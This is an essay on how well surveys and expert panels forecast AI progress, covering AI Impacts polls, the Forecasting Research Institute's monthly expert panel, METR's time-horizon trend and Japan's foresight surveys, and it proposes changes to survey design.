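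NISTEP's picture of the future has changed. Its 2010 description of life in 2025 left out machines that converse or write. *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測* (2026), an article on the final report of the new project, says that AI and robots are now among the "partners" people will live alongside in 2050.

### Polls of AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. These surveys are much bigger than the polls of 2006–2013. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The 738 respondents in 2022 had said 2060, thirteen years later. ChatGPT came out during the fourteen months between the two surveys.

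Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when every occupation would become fully automatable. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers ought to be close. The wording changed the date five times as much as the arrival of ChatGPT did. Respondents may picture a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation" and a list of chores when they read "task", but nobody knows which interpretation gives the better forecast.

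More than a thousand researchers answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem as about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the timing error is +28 years, far worse than any of the late errors for AI topics in the national surveys. AI Impacts published the survey that same month, 21 months after collecting the answers.

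A lack of expertise is unlikely to explain this mistake. Every respondent had published at a top AI conference, and in the 2023 survey Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, so there was little sign that enthusiasts were overrepresented. Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, made much the same mistake, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea.

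### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, answer the same questions. The answers are probabilities or quantities, and most of the questions have outcomes that anyone can check. Panelists also explain their answers, which Delphi surveys rarely let them do.

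Several questions have been resolved or nearly resolved. The table draws on Todd, who joined the panel, and on two of the institute's accounts, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last row uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

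| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | On average, well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Best score on another hard coding test | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
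| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves, or greatly helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts: 10% chance by the end of 2027 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

Every forecast was too cautious, but most of them depend on how fast language models improve at mathematics and code. If the panel misjudges that, five or six answers will be wrong together, so these errors are weaker evidence against the panel than the same number of independent errors would be.

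Probabilities at least make the errors measurable. The Brier score squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. If the September solution holds, the experts' 10% on the mathematics problem scores:

(1 − 0.10)² = 0.81

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. One bad score proves little, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But scores over dozens of questions, which Japan's assessors never had, will show whose forecasts deserve attention.

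The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence comes with an unusually careful definition. The system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it happened, the median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. People will quote 2050, but that leaves out the other 20%. An overall chance of 50% requires 62.5% on the conditional scale, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%, and this falls in about 2057:

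2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) ÷ (75 − 50) = 2057.5

The experts' answers on time horizons don't fit together well. The record at 80% success stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. They also expected a model to reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.23 doublings, so if we take the middle of 2030:

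42 months ÷ 1.23 = 34 months per doubling

Progress would have to become almost five times slower right after the end of 2026. Some panelists may have expected a slowdown, but it seems more likely that they answered one question by looking at the trend and the other by imagining what an eight-hour task feels like.

The panel rates the importance of AI as a single technology, which the old surveys never did. Experts give a 70% chance that AI will be at least a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, by 2040. That includes 24% for something on the scale of agriculture and 11% for something on the scale of the rise of humans. Among experts who answered both times, the average rating rose only slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

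### Extending a measured trend

METR's time horizons need no panel to guess a date. Its staff time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, run the models on the same tasks and fit a curve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon at 50% success is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If that continued for a year, the horizon in November 2027 would be:

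27 × 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 272 hours

That is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If doubling slowed to every seven months, about the average pace from 2019 to 2025, the figure would be 89 hours.

The trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. But that is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. Few topics in Japan's surveys had forecast dates that were reliable to within four months.

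Forecasters who use the trend have still struggled with it. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative because a new model had scored about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, which may have been better than Cotra thought in March, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact. Another early forecast, in *METR time horizons*, was that the fast trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

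To turn a time horizon into a date that matters to a ministry, somebody has to decide what horizon would, for example, let a company do without human programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts for this milestone. In April, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon at 80% success from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, and it partly explains why his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to the milestone, and added two other measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

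The more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks cover enough kinds of work. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and success that no program can score. Its November update added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sharpe's 2003 extrapolation of chip speed had a similar weakness. METR's approach is much better because it measures ability directly, but it still covers mostly one kind of ability.

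### Old faults in new surveys

Fixed topic lists have survived mainly in Japan. Its panels chose the topics before June 2024, and a respondent who had seen o1 that September could not have added a topic. NISTEP partly remedies this by putting an open question to about 1,900 experts every year to help with the next list. The monthly panel can add new questions, but its organisers still choose them and favour those with answers that can be checked.

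Wording effects are as strong as ever, and now they also affect how people report the results. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post for the panel, drew criticism for reporting a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, one of three scenarios for 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best match. Someone certain that 23% would choose it would have answered 23% while giving rapid progress no chance of being chosen by a majority. The institute corrected the post and the report. By the spring it was asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree, which avoids the problem.

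Most surveys still date milestones separately, as the panel's time-horizon answers show. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. Eighteen people are too few to rely on, but a similar question in 2005 could have linked translation, speech and vision.

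Among experts, secrecy is now a bigger problem than ignorance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. It concluded that progress was running at about twice its historical rate, but says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) could not see that evidence, but they responded to the conclusion within five days. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* brought forward their date for an AI that outclasses human AI researchers. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and now they all thought 2027 likely.

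People inside AI companies expect more from AI than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. Staff may know more, or people who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to work there. The earlier polls had the same problem when they surveyed people at conferences on general AI. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months and nearly everyone else too pessimistic.

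A self-selected group can also forecast well. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 drew people with fairly short AI timelines, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks. It underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

### Forecasting during a boom

There is a good argument that 2005 has nothing to teach today's forecasters, because the experts of that time were working before the surge in AI and overlooked machine learning, the method behind it. Nobody forecasting AI in 2026 can miss it. Forecasters are now more likely to assume wrongly that the current approach will keep improving at the current rate, and that success at coding will spread to every other kind of work.

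Japan's 1987 survey may be a better comparison because its panels, like today's forecasters, were writing during an AI boom. One of their topics was a teaching machine with the knowledge of a veteran teacher. Chatbots now tutor millions of students, but nobody built them by extracting what veteran teachers know. The panels took AI seriously but apparently assumed it would keep using the method of the day.

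The comparison with 1987 is imperfect because expert systems never had a measured record of improvement like METR's, which goes back to models from 2019. That trend continued, and even sped up, when companies began training reasoning models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Unlike a survey topic that specifies "expert systems", a forecast that extends a measured ability can remain accurate when the underlying technique changes.

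However, Epoch AI cautions that tasks with answers that are harder to verify may not have seen the same acceleration. If companies can't find a good way to train models on judgement, forecasts that project the coding trend onto management or medicine will be too early. On a strict reading, Japan's 2005 respondents were too early by about eight years, often because a topic's wording covered the whole of a job, such as half of everything lawyers and judges do. The topic "Halving working hours" is also worded that broadly.

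Recent track records can't settle this. Todd scored forecasts over 18 months of rapid progress, which makes forecasters who extrapolate look better than those who expect a return to normal. Todd admits to having often split the difference between the old trend and the new one in early 2025, which was sensible given the evidence at the time but did worse than following the new trend. The same forecasters might rank in the opposite order over a period that included a slowdown.

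### Changes to survey design

The easiest improvement would be to include methods among the survey topics, since Japan's 2005 survey left out learning from data. A survey today should ask how much of AI's progress over the next ten years will come from training on checkable tasks, bigger models, robots' experience, or a method nobody has thought of yet. A third of the respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll ticked that last option. Including it would also expose the opposite error, because a panel that gives an unknown method no chance is extrapolating from the methods it knows.

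Organisers should leave the first round open, as Gordon and Helmer did in 1964, and let respondents add topics before the second. They should also publish the candidates they reject, which the National Intelligence Council didn't do in 2008.

Each topic needs an easy event and a hard event, with a named test for each, because the median error for the 2005 AI topics differed by about seven years between lenient and strict readings. For "general-purpose AI at least as good as experts", the easy event might be beating the typical professional on written tasks in twenty named occupations, and the hard one could use the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. People who didn't work on the survey should assess the results, since both of NISTEP's checks relied partly on people who had.

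Linking topics is harder, because Japan's 44 AI topics make 946 possible pairs and no respondent will answer a question for each pair about how one topic affects the other. But a few general questions would provide most of the benefit. For example, one extra line on the form could be "If general-purpose AI matches experts by 2030, when will AI form and test its own hypotheses?" With a similar question, the respondents of 2005 might have noticed that they had given three different dates for much the same translating machine.

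Respondents should give probabilities for fixed years instead of choosing one period, and organisers should publish the full spread of answers with the reasons people give at both ends. A median hid the answers of experts who expected cloning early, and in 2026 it would hide those of anyone who expects AI progress to stop suddenly.

When a question's wording could strongly affect the answers, organisers can write two versions and give each to half the respondents. If the answers differ by 69 years, that gap should appear in the headline alongside the median.

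A survey should also set a minimum number of specialists per topic and report their answers separately. Only two people claimed high expertise on shogi in 2005, too few to be a useful sample. For AI, some of the specialists should be outsiders with access to companies' confidential results. METR could still publish its main conclusions when Anthropic redacted evidence, and these outsiders could likewise publish probabilities while the evidence stays confidential.

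Survey speed matters more for AI than for most subjects. NISTEP took about eight months from the planned end of its second round to publication, and AI Impacts took 21 months. Surveying every five years is fine for topics like nuclear fusion or concrete that lasts 150 years, but the AI questions could go to a smaller group every few months, with answers collected within weeks.

Organisers should not limit themselves to questions they can score quickly. Japan's information panel of 2001 kept to known principles and produced a list of modest improvements. A survey made entirely of benchmarks would repeat that mistake. Perhaps a quarter of the questions should be ones that only people can judge, such as whether an AI's research ideas were worth pursuing, and the judges should be appointed before anyone answers.
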